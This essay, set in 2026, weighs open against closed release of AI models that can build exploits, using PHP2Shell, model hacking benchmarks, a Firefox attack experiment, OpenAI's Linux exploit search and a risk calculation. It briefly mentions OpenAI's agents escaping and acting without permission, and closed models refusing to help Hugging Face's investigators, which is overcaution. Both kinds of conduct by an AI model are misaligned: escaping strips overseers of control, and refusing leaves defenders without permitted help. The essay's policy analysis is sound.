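One person who posted the reference numbers apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Lorenc defended Chainguard's early release, saying he had consulted several researchers first. The PHP Foundation, which supports PHP's development, objected that attackers could study Chainguard's repaired version before other users could get the patch.

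But outsiders appear to have known about the flaws before the leak. Hacktron, a security company, reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, three days before the reference numbers spread. Amazon could not tell how the attacker got the details. The attacker may have discovered the flaws independently or learned about them from someone inside the embargo. If the discovery was independent, keeping the flaws secret any longer would have protected defenders less than the embargo's members expected.

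The PHP Foundation's director said nobody had reported exploitation before the patch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Her statement is compatible with Amazon's finding if she meant successful break-ins, since an attempt on a decoy harms no real organisation.

### Attempts and confirmed damage

The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of hacking attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and then millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, but the outages still caused disruption.

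Confirmed break-ins were far fewer. The clearest case involves Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which control traffic between a network and the outside world. Their management pages run on PHP, and some owners had left those pages open to the internet. On 26 October the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to gain full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers also took over an internal management server. Palo Alto's researchers verified the attackers' tools and the reported results.

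Hacktron notes that Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. A compromised firewall would give an attacker a good way into a utility's network, but no report links these break-ins to an interruption to power or water.

The other October flaws show a similar difference between attempts and known damage:

| Flaw | Patch released | Attempts | Confirmed result |
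| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | Millions, the first recorded on 17 October | 24 firewalls and one internal server |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attacks from 17 October | Attackers installed software for mining cryptocurrency and relaying traffic; no count of victims |
| Brotli, a decompression program inside other software | 21 October | CISA lists it as exploited | Few public details; one recorded attack failed in all 50 laboratory repeats |
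| GitLab, a store for program code | 12 October for an earlier flaw | Attempts, including one on Alpine Linux | None |

Plex had released its patch more than two months before the attacks, which began the day after researchers published a description of the flaws. The attacks hit users who had not installed the patch. Alpine Linux tried to patch its GitLab server but first installed the wrong version. When it later installed the right one, the flaw remained because the repair was in a component that Alpine's version did not include.

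The count of PHP2Shell break-ins could still grow. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says that confirmed compromises usually come to light weeks or months later. But about three weeks after the patch, ITPro still reported only a handful of compromises, so attackers had probably not broken into a large share of the world's websites.

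Many organisations patched quickly, though far from all. In Wiz's data, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was still investigating whether 354 products contained the flaws. Nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware. PHP did publish minimal fixes for some of these versions.

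Defenders won this race partly because they were faster and partly because PHP2Shell was hard to use. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that an attacker needs to know exactly which build of PHP a server runs. An exploit that works on one server usually has to be adapted for the next.

### Hacktron's comparison of open and closed models

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested whether five models, given a working exploit for one PHP server, could adapt it to another. The new target ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and a second program relayed its traffic. The models could reach the target only through web requests and had to retrieve a secret file to prove they had got in.

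| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Got in | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Got in | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Worked only on a local copy | More than 20 hours | $26.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed at the first step | More than 20 hours | $4.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed at the first step | More than 18 hours | $119.94 |

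Hacktron suggests that this gap may help explain why so few servers were hacked. Developers of closed models vet and monitor the people who get their best hacking models, so attackers mostly have to rely on open-weight ones. Other possible reasons it gives are that stolen data can be hard to turn into money and that criminals risk prison.

The test was realistic in that the models had to attack a server they could not inspect. But it had only one target and one reported result per model, so luck may have affected which models succeeded. GLM-5.3 cost about a quarter as much as Mythos 5.1, and an attacker could afford to run it again. Hacktron is a partner of OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that succeeded.

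The explanation must also account for attackers who succeeded without any known help from a closed model. Somebody adapted PHP2Shell to Palo Alto's firewalls. In a public challenge, a hacker broke into an unpatched PHP server after about 19 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. For roughly the first ten of those hours, the server's configuration made the attack impossible. Hacktron's attempt with Mythos worked on a copy of the server in under two hours but failed on the real one, which other contestants kept crashing.

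The gap is also smaller for easier work. For *open weight models vs frontier models*, Hacktron ran eight models in its own testing product and counted the real flaws each found in a web application. The open-weight models came close to the best closed ones. Attackers who can choose among thousands of badly written websites may not need a model that can handle PHP2Shell.

### Epoch AI's patch-gap experiment

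*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on attacking the Firefox browser. Epoch told the model which version to attack and gave it the public changes Mozilla had made to the code since that version. The model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws and turn those flaws into an attack on users who did not yet have the fixes.

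GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Epoch tried, which were released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The work took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. It produced a web page that could read files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, without a further click.

The six successes are not fully independent, because they all relied on the same unpublished flaw. Firefox runs web pages in an isolated process, and an attacker has to escape from it to reach the user's files. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the flaw each time and used it to escape. Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October after Epoch reported it, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly the model would find another way out. The attack needed this zero-day as well as recently repaired flaws, which makes GLM-5.3's achievement more impressive but also means that closing the patch gap alone would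 not have removed every flaw in the attack.

Epoch could not produce a similar attack on Chrome after spending about $100,000. The cost of an attack can evidently differ by a factor of a hundred or more between similar products, so a software maker's own security work still matters a great deal. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where he defends his forecast that open-weight models would cause no sudden disaster, that an attacker also has to get people to visit the malicious page.

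Epoch and Hacktron got different results with GLM-5.3, but they tested it on different tasks. Everyone who runs a given version of Firefox has nearly the same program, so a model can practise on a copy until the attack works. A PHP server's memory depends on its settings and the software around it, much of which an attacker can't see. In Hacktron's test, GLM-5.3 also succeeded on its local copy and failed only against the remote server. Standard products that an attacker can buy or download, including many industrial controllers, are therefore more exposed to open-weight models than unusual server set-ups are.

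### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a much larger search, which OpenAI ran on the Linux kernel in mid-October with an unreleased model. One group of agents chose the parts of the code that an ordinary user could reach, about 7 percent of the total. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724.

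The agents then built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer with standard protections. OpenAI counted 948 exploits after grouping those that relied on the same flaw. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit. Three months earlier, in July, OpenAI had spent $513,690 on a similar search with GPT-5.6 Sol and found 166 exploits, at about $3,100 each.

To use these flaws, an attacker must already have a limited account on the computer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), so the flaws don't let anyone break in from the internet. In the firewall attacks, the attackers used PHP2Shell to get in and then a Linux flaw of this kind to take full control.

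The October search found far more flaws than the July search, even after three months of repairs to the kernel, so Linux clearly still had many left. Anderson's K/t formula would lead us to expect this, because testing removes the easiest flaws first and leaves many smaller ones for a better tool to find. If that many flaws remain, defenders can fix hundreds and still miss the one that a particular attacker has found.

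When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, kernel developers had already fixed 61 flaws, were preparing patches for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public. Help Net Security and Infobae count these among the 948 flaws in OpenAI's analysis, while Hackaday describes them as additional flaws found by other people. If they were among the 948, up to four in ten were no longer known only to OpenAI. That would weaken the case for secrecy, because attackers with good tools could probably find many of the flaws too. The other 545 would have no public patch or discussion.

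The agents proposed a patch for each flaw, but maintainers still have to judge the patches. OpenAI's researchers check every report and patch before sending it. This check matters because in an early run, 20 of 200 exploits worked through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. If a maintainer had relied on such a report and fixed only the named flaw, the exploit would still have worked.

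Large companies pay many of the developers who work on Linux, but the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Between July and October, PHP disclosed 15 security flaws and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Anthropic had run into the same shortage of people when it scanned open source projects. Across all software, Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January.

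A company that uses a closed model to search shared software for flaws should therefore also pay people to review and maintain the fixes. Otherwise it adds to a queue of known, unfixed flaws, and each additional person who handles a report might leak it. OpenAI has been reporting the most serious Linux flaws first and the rest gradually, as the kernel's developers suggested.

Repairing flaws found by closed models can also help attackers who have only open ones. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI's prediction that leading models will discover a project's flaws and that "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". Epoch's experiment suggests that the second part is already partly true. A closed model can find a flaw that no open-weight model could. The patch protects users who install it, but it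 also shows everyone where the flaw was, so users who don't install it may be in more danger than before the discovery.

### How long industrial equipment stays unpatched

Utilities often install patches late. A website's owner can usually update PHP and restart the server within minutes, but a water company may have to stop a pump to update its controller, so it waits for planned maintenance. It also has to check that the new software won't disrupt the process.

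The best measurement of this delay dates from 2017. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 internet-connected industrial devices. Fewer than 30 percent had moved to a repaired version within 60 days after a vulnerability was announced. The study covers only devices that outsiders could reach. Utilities may patch equipment behind a gateway on a different schedule, perhaps even later because it seems protected.

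Epoch's agents needed two days at most to attack Firefox, and Claroty's refrigeration test took under half an hour. Neither test measures an attack on a working water plant, but the gap between hours to attack and months to patch is so large that somewhat faster patching would not close it. Some equipment never gets patched, including many of the older Danfoss controllers in French supermarkets.

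For this equipment, a few months' lead over open-weight models helps mainly if utilities use it to take controllers off the internet, change default passwords and tighten the gateways between networks. These measures protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, and utilities can take them without waiting for the manufacturer.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Some weaknesses can't be removed with an ordinary patch. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves who sent them. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a line of code won't remove them.

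The remedy is to replace the cryptography with newer "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers. These rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect the versions NIST has standardised. The companies will move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries.

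The two developers report no immediate threat to the public. A few days earlier, the NSA had warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both can be true if using the weaknesses still takes rare skill or a lot of computing power, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

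This is a stronger case for keeping a model closed than PHP2Shell is. Two companies could hold back the method while others began a replacement that will take years. If the same models had been available for download, anyone able to run them could have looked for the weaknesses before defenders knew there was anything to replace. Swire's conditions also favor secrecy more here than for a browser flaw, because defenders can't act quickly on the details.

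But secrecy may not last long enough. Two developers made such discoveries independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later if they learn the method. Meanwhile, the companies and the US government decide who learns which systems are weakest. A power company abroad can follow the general advice to replace its cryptography, but it can't tell from the public statement which connections to replace first.

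## Weigh the two release models against each other

The value of a closed model's head start depends on what attackers could do without the model and how defenders use the time. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published in 2024, sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. They thought the debate over open models had become heated partly because each study covered only some of these steps.

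### The marginal-risk method

The paper applies the steps to one threat from hacking, the automated search for vulnerabilities:

| Step | What to work out | The 2024 answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, with what resources, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | What attackers can do without open-weight models | A lot, since free tools already automate part of the search and an attacker needs only one flaw |
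| 3. Existing defences | What already stops them | Layers of protection, the same search tools, and payments to people who report flaws |
| 4. Added risk | Evidence that open-weight models make things worse, compared with today or with a closed release | No known case of a malicious user succeeding this way |
| 5. New defences | How easily defenders can respond | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
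| 6. Assumptions | What has to stay true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and attack does not suddenly gain on defence |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found gaps in six. None of those six was enough to show that open-weight models had increased the danger to society, though the gaps didn't make the studies wrong.

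Several of the 2024 answers are now out of date, with the biggest change in the fourth step. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, and at least one successful hacker appeared to be using DeepSeek. But nobody has confirmed a break-in with a model running on the attacker's own hardware, so the evidence of what open-weight models can do has grown much faster than the evidence of harm.

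The fourth step also allows a comparison with a closed release, and the paper warned against assuming that the closed release is safer. Developers of closed models have since misjudged their users. Their models helped the GTG-1002 hackers and refused to help Hugging Face's investigators.

The assumptions in the sixth step now look weaker. Trusted access programmes give some defenders better tools than attackers have, but many defenders aren't in them. Investment is a bigger problem, because open source projects have too few people to fix the flaws that models find.

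A marginal estimate also needs a new baseline whenever someone publishes a better model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the baseline had already moved too far for restrictions on Mythos to matter. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a call to action on AI. Uren took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. His argument was slightly premature in June, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was still far behind Mythos Preview. The release of GLM-5.3 has since made it much stronger.

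Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't settle a release decision by itself. It doesn't compare benefits with risks or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can combine attackers' access to a model with defenders' progress on patching. Suppose each month's exposure is the share of attackers who can use the model multiplied by the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched. If half of all attackers can use the model and 40 percent of systems are unpatched, exposure that month is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Total exposure is the sum of the monthly figures, so a total of 1 is equivalent to one month in which every attacker can use the model and no vulnerable system has been patched.

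Only one of the inputs comes from a measurement. The others are illustrative:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time until an equally good open-weight model appears | 4 months | Measured: the low end of the 4 to 7 months that AISI found |
| Attackers who can use an open-weight model | 100 percent | Illustrative |
| Attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards | 10 percent | Illustrative |
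| Time for the number of unpatched systems to halve | 3 months | Illustrative |
| The same for slow industrial equipment | 24 months | Illustrative |

If the number of unpatched systems halves every h months, the share still unpatched after t months is 2^(−t/h). Adding this up over all future time gives h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × h.

With an open release, every attacker has the model from the start, so total exposure is 1.44 × 3, or 4.33.

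With a closed release, the first four months would add 2.61 to the exposure if every attacker had the model. Only a tenth of them do, so those months add 0.26. When the equally capable open-weight model appears, every attacker can use it, but only 40 percent of systems are still unpatched, which adds 0.40 × 4.33, or 1.72. The total is 1.98, less than half the exposure from an open release.

For industrial equipment, total exposure is 34.6 with open release and 31.2 with closed release. Closed release reduces exposure by only about 10 percent because 89 percent of the equipment is still unpatched when the open-weight model arrives. If the lag is seven months, the top of AISI's range, total exposure with closed release falls to 1.21 for ordinary systems and 28.9 for industrial equipment.

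So far the calculation assumes that defenders patch equally fast under either release. But some defenders can't use a closed model to find and fix flaws. Suppose the number of unpatched systems therefore takes 12 months to halve during the lag, and 3 months again once defenders have the open-weight model. Closed release then gives 3.79, not much better than the 4.33 for open release.

| Case | Open release | Closed release |
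| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatched systems halve every 3 months | 4.33 | 1.98 |
| They halve every 24 months | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| They halve every 3 months, but every 12 while only the closed model exists | 4.33 | 3.79 |

In the last case, open release becomes the safer choice once more than 25 percent of attackers get past the closed model's safeguards. There is a simple rule behind this figure. Open release wins if

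share of attackers let through × halving time under closure > halving time under open release

The numbers above are at the break-even point, since 0.25 × 12 = 3. If only 10 percent get through, closure would have to stretch the halving time from 3 months to more than 30 for open release to have the smaller total. The length of the lag cancels out of this rule, so a longer lag widens the gap between the two totals but doesn't change which is smaller.

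The calculation leaves out theft. Against a spy service that steals the weights during the lag, closed release has no advantage.

It also leaves out agents that act without permission, as OpenAI's did, because that risk doesn't depend on how many customers get past the safeguards.

The two totals also leave out irreversibility. Nobody can take back an open release, so if the totals are close, there is some reason to keep a model closed until more is known.

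The calculation also makes two simplifications that matter for infrastructure. It treats all attackers as equally dangerous, but the 10 percent who get past good safeguards are probably among the more skilled. It also follows a fixed set of flaws until someone patches them, whereas better models keep finding new ones. The totals therefore show how the inputs affect each other but can't predict the number of attacks.

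### Whether closure slows defenders down

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 235 by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the other side of the argument.

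The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. Both problems had recently occurred, when outsiders couldn't see that OpenAI's agents were escaping and when every customer lost Claude Fable 5 on the same evening.

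Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face signed the letter, thinks openness is the fastest way to get these abilities to everyone and "not just the biggest companies", according to the Chinese state news service ECNS. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues that without open models, only a few rich organisations would have the best defensive tools. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded from the July attack that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security".

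In the example, these claims mean that closed release makes the halving time longer. That is plausible, but the slowdown has to be very large to outweigh safeguards that stop 90 percent of attackers. The argument is much stronger against a closed model with poor safeguards, such as Grok 4.5. If nearly every attacker can get past the safeguards, even a slight delay in patching makes open release the better choice.

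The Hugging Face case supports the letter less than its signatories suggest. Staff there were investigating a break-in, and the case doesn't show that anyone patched more slowly because a better model was closed. However, the example counts only unpatched systems, so it leaves out the real help that open-weight models gave during an attack. Delangue has also claimed that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, according to The Next Web.

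Sacks's complaint is about filters, which a closed developer could loosen without publishing the weights. Suppose this lets 30 percent of attackers through instead of 10, but brings the halving time during the lag back from 12 months to 3. Exposure then falls from 3.79 to 2.50. If filters hold defenders back as much as Sacks believes, loosening them is worthwhile even though more attackers benefit.

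In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wants developers to offer strong hacking functions widely through closed models, with monitoring and quick responses to abuse. He also wants American companies to release more open weights. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone attacks it. A skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so it has less to gain from AI.

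Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers watch for misuse. But in the known cases, monitoring didn't deter the GTG-1002 hackers or the intruder at Monterrey's water company. If monitoring deters few attackers, wider access would let in more of them than he assumes.

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a study that gives some direct evidence of how closed access affects defenders. The study covered 13 large US companies that got Mythos Preview in April. Compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't join, the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Their own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32. Outside researchers who had been looking for flaws in these companies' software moved on to other companies'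 products, so those other companies may have benefited too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. Anthropic also chose the 13 companies with access, and they may have been improving quickly anyway. The study counts disclosed flaws, while exposure depends on whether patches are installed. It suggests that keeping the model closed sped up the work of the companies with access, but it can't show how much faster everyone else would have worked if Anthropic had published the weights.

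### Anthropic's reply to the letter

In Anthropic's published reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems.

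He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. But his example is biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly and a defence would take years. Software makers can sometimes send out a patch within days, so the comparison doesn't apply to most hacking. It fits industrial equipment better, because defenders of pumps and controllers, with a halving time of 24 months, are also too slow to make much use of a model that everyone gets at once.

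Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and to use the results to decide whether open models add risk. Such tests can measure how well a model hacks and how often people get around its safeguards, but not how quickly water companies install patches, which matters as much in the example as the share of attackers who get through. Amodei also doesn't say in his reply what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, calls the statement ambiguous because Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

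Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, was less cautious. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes him as saying in November that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". They do carry more risk in that the developer can't withdraw them once they are released, but total exposure can be higher with a closed model if its safeguards are weak and defenders lose enough time. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation answered that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. This applies to flaws in the model itself, but it does little for a utility whose equipment has flaws that the model can find.

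Sacks and others suspect another motive, and say that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, with safety rules that protect the biggest companies from competition. Anthropic would gain if customers had fewer open models to choose from, while NVIDIA sells chips to people who run them. These interests don't change the calculation, but they are good reasons to have outsiders measure its inputs, especially the share of attackers who get past a closed model's safeguards.

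### Brockman's warning and the use of the lead

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window* on 17 August, between the announcement of GLM-5.3 and the release of its weights. He wrote that open-weight models were only a few months behind at hacking and that the next one seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name that model, but his post links to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

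Brockman wants organisations to use the time remaining before the release to give their security staff AI agents, start with internet-facing systems, and work through the flaws they already know about. He doesn't ask anyone to stop it. He says he asked GPT-5.6 Sol, through an ordinary OpenAI product, to check his personal website, and that it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He says many of them probably weren't exploitable by themselves.

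His strategy does well in the example. If defenders with a closed model cut the halving time from 3 months to 2 during the lag, closed release gives an exposure of 1.30 instead of 1.98. For industrial equipment, faster patching reduces exposure far more than secrecy does. Cutting the halving time from 24 months to 12 lowers exposure to 17.3 even with an open release, while a closed release without faster patching lowers it only to 31.2.

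Getting utilities to work that fast is difficult. Unlike a water company's controllers, Brockman's website was a simple set of pages with one owner, who could approve every change immediately. OpenAI also sells the tools he recommends, though he tells readers to consider competitors' products and says that getting a capable tool to defenders matters more than which one it is.

Events since August partly support his forecast. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure at building exploits as a reason for doubt, but GLM-5.3 did much better. Attacks became more frequent in October, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 caused the increase.

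The lead may also be shorter for some attacks than for others. In November, the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks, Mediafax reports. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent. In the harder network, where the models had to pass through one organisation to reach another, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. A run with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Keeping OpenAI's model closed does not delay attacks that DeepSeek can already complete.

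### Lambert's forecast

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that security incidents would have increased as existing trends sped up, but without a sudden leap in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed.

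Lambert was answering people who had predicted much worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". Lambert pointed out that people who warned of unprecedented harm from current open models had made a testable prediction, and he expected it to prove false.

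On 30 October, after PHP2Shell and the other flaws that month, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability but not collapse. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had already treated Mythos as a harder case than GPT-4, because attacks on computer infrastructure were a more tangible danger than the ones people had worried about with GPT-4.

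The example shows a problem with Lambert's evidence. When the weights of GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, defenders had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for more than four months. If Anthropic's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model before any of that work was done. In the example, attackers who get the model after four months find only 40 percent of the vulnerable systems still unpatched. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened after an open release in April, and it may have been quiet partly because Anthropic kept its weights closed, which Lambert thought unnecessary.

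His broader claim holds up better. Going from 1.98 to 4.33 more than doubles exposure, which is serious but fits his word "acceleration". Even doubled exposure might lead to a limited number of break-ins, because few attempts may succeed. Attackers tried PHP2Shell millions of times in October, with few confirmed break-ins. But PHP2Shell was unusually hard to use, and attacks on easier flaws might succeed more often.

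Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and "public infrastructure" actually going down. In the example, an open release in April leaves slow industrial equipment only about a tenth more exposed than a closed one. That supports his view that openness would have changed little there, but the reason is uncomfortable, since most of the exposure remains whichever release the developer chooses.

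### Alexander's case for waiting

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander's August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, takes neither side. He worries about AI escaping human control and doubts that open weights can last, but he doesn't want to campaign against them. He says most AI safety organisations have also stayed quietly neutral.

He reasons that people hate paying to prevent a disaster but are eager to act, or overreact, once something bad has happened. So it makes sense to use political capital on prevention only when it would be too late to respond after the first bad event. He thinks an AI takeover would be like that, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. But if criminals used open models to hack people, he expects governments would step in after billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapsed.

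He also holds back because only a downloaded model truly belongs to its user, which he thinks could make the difference between free people and corporate serfs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute similarly considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The example neither supports nor weakens this argument, since it measures only exposure to hacking.

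Alexander's argument works for most office systems. If unpatched systems halve every three months and a government reacts six months after an open release, 75 percent of the exposure is already over. The reaction is too late for that part, but only a quarter remains, and new rules can cover the next model. For industrial equipment, only 16 percent is over after six months. A ban couldn't recall the copies attackers already have, so the other 84 percent would still lie ahead unless utilities disconnected or patched their equipment. Alexander also tolerates billions of dollars in losses from waiting, which is easier to accept when data is stolen than when a hospital loses power.

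Still, an early ban would have done little to protect that equipment either, because closing models reduces its exposure by only a tenth in the example. If political capital is scarce, as Alexander says, using it to get old controllers off the internet would achieve more than fighting over weights. That would also guard against the overreaction he expects. If governments panic after an attack and ban open models, utilities could keep using the copies they have but might not be able to get better ones legally.

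## Choose a form of release and the rules around it

A developer whose model is good at hacking has at least six options, from publishing the weights immediately to never publishing them, and each suits a different situation.

| Form of release | Situation that favours it | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted only | The model is well ahead of anything people can download | Outsiders keep finding cheap, reusable jailbreaks |
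| Hosted with trusted access | Defenders need functions that the filters block | Approved accounts turn up in attacks, or approval takes longer than an attack |
| Weights for vetted partners | A few capable defenders can't send their data outside | A partner can't account for every copy |
| Delayed weights | Defenders can install particular fixes during the delay | The date arrives and most of the fixes are missing |
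| Weaker or filtered open model | Users can do their work without the dangerous skill | Outsiders restore the skill for a few thousand dollars |
| Immediate open release | An equally good model is already available to download | Attackers switch to the new model |

The decision should depend most on what attackers can already download. In December 2026, there is therefore little security reason to keep a model closed if it is no better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. A developer can also compare its model with the best open-weight model from a year earlier, to keep a series of small increases in capability from adding up to a large one.

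A developer can sometimes fix a weakness without changing the form of release. Grok 4.5's hacking safeguards were easy to get around, but xAI could strengthen them because it still held the weights.

Giving weights to vetted partners goes further than trusted access, and the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of partners. Suppose each partner has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking its copy. With five partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. With fifty, it is 64 percent. The 2 percent is illustrative, but any realistic figure would favour a very short list of partners.

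A weaker open model is often the best compromise for defence. Cisco's small models for locating known vulnerabilities, for example, help a utility check its software but aren't much use for writing a new exploit. The developer should test whether the model stays weak by trying to train it to write exploits, with roughly the budget a criminal group might have. If a few weeks of extra training are enough, the model's weakness offers little protection.

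### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights on 28 August. In between, customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API while the company did more safety evaluation and hardening, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously said publicly that it was delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

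Besides tests by vetted security partners, Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two depend on Z.ai's servers, so only the protection from training comes with the released weights.

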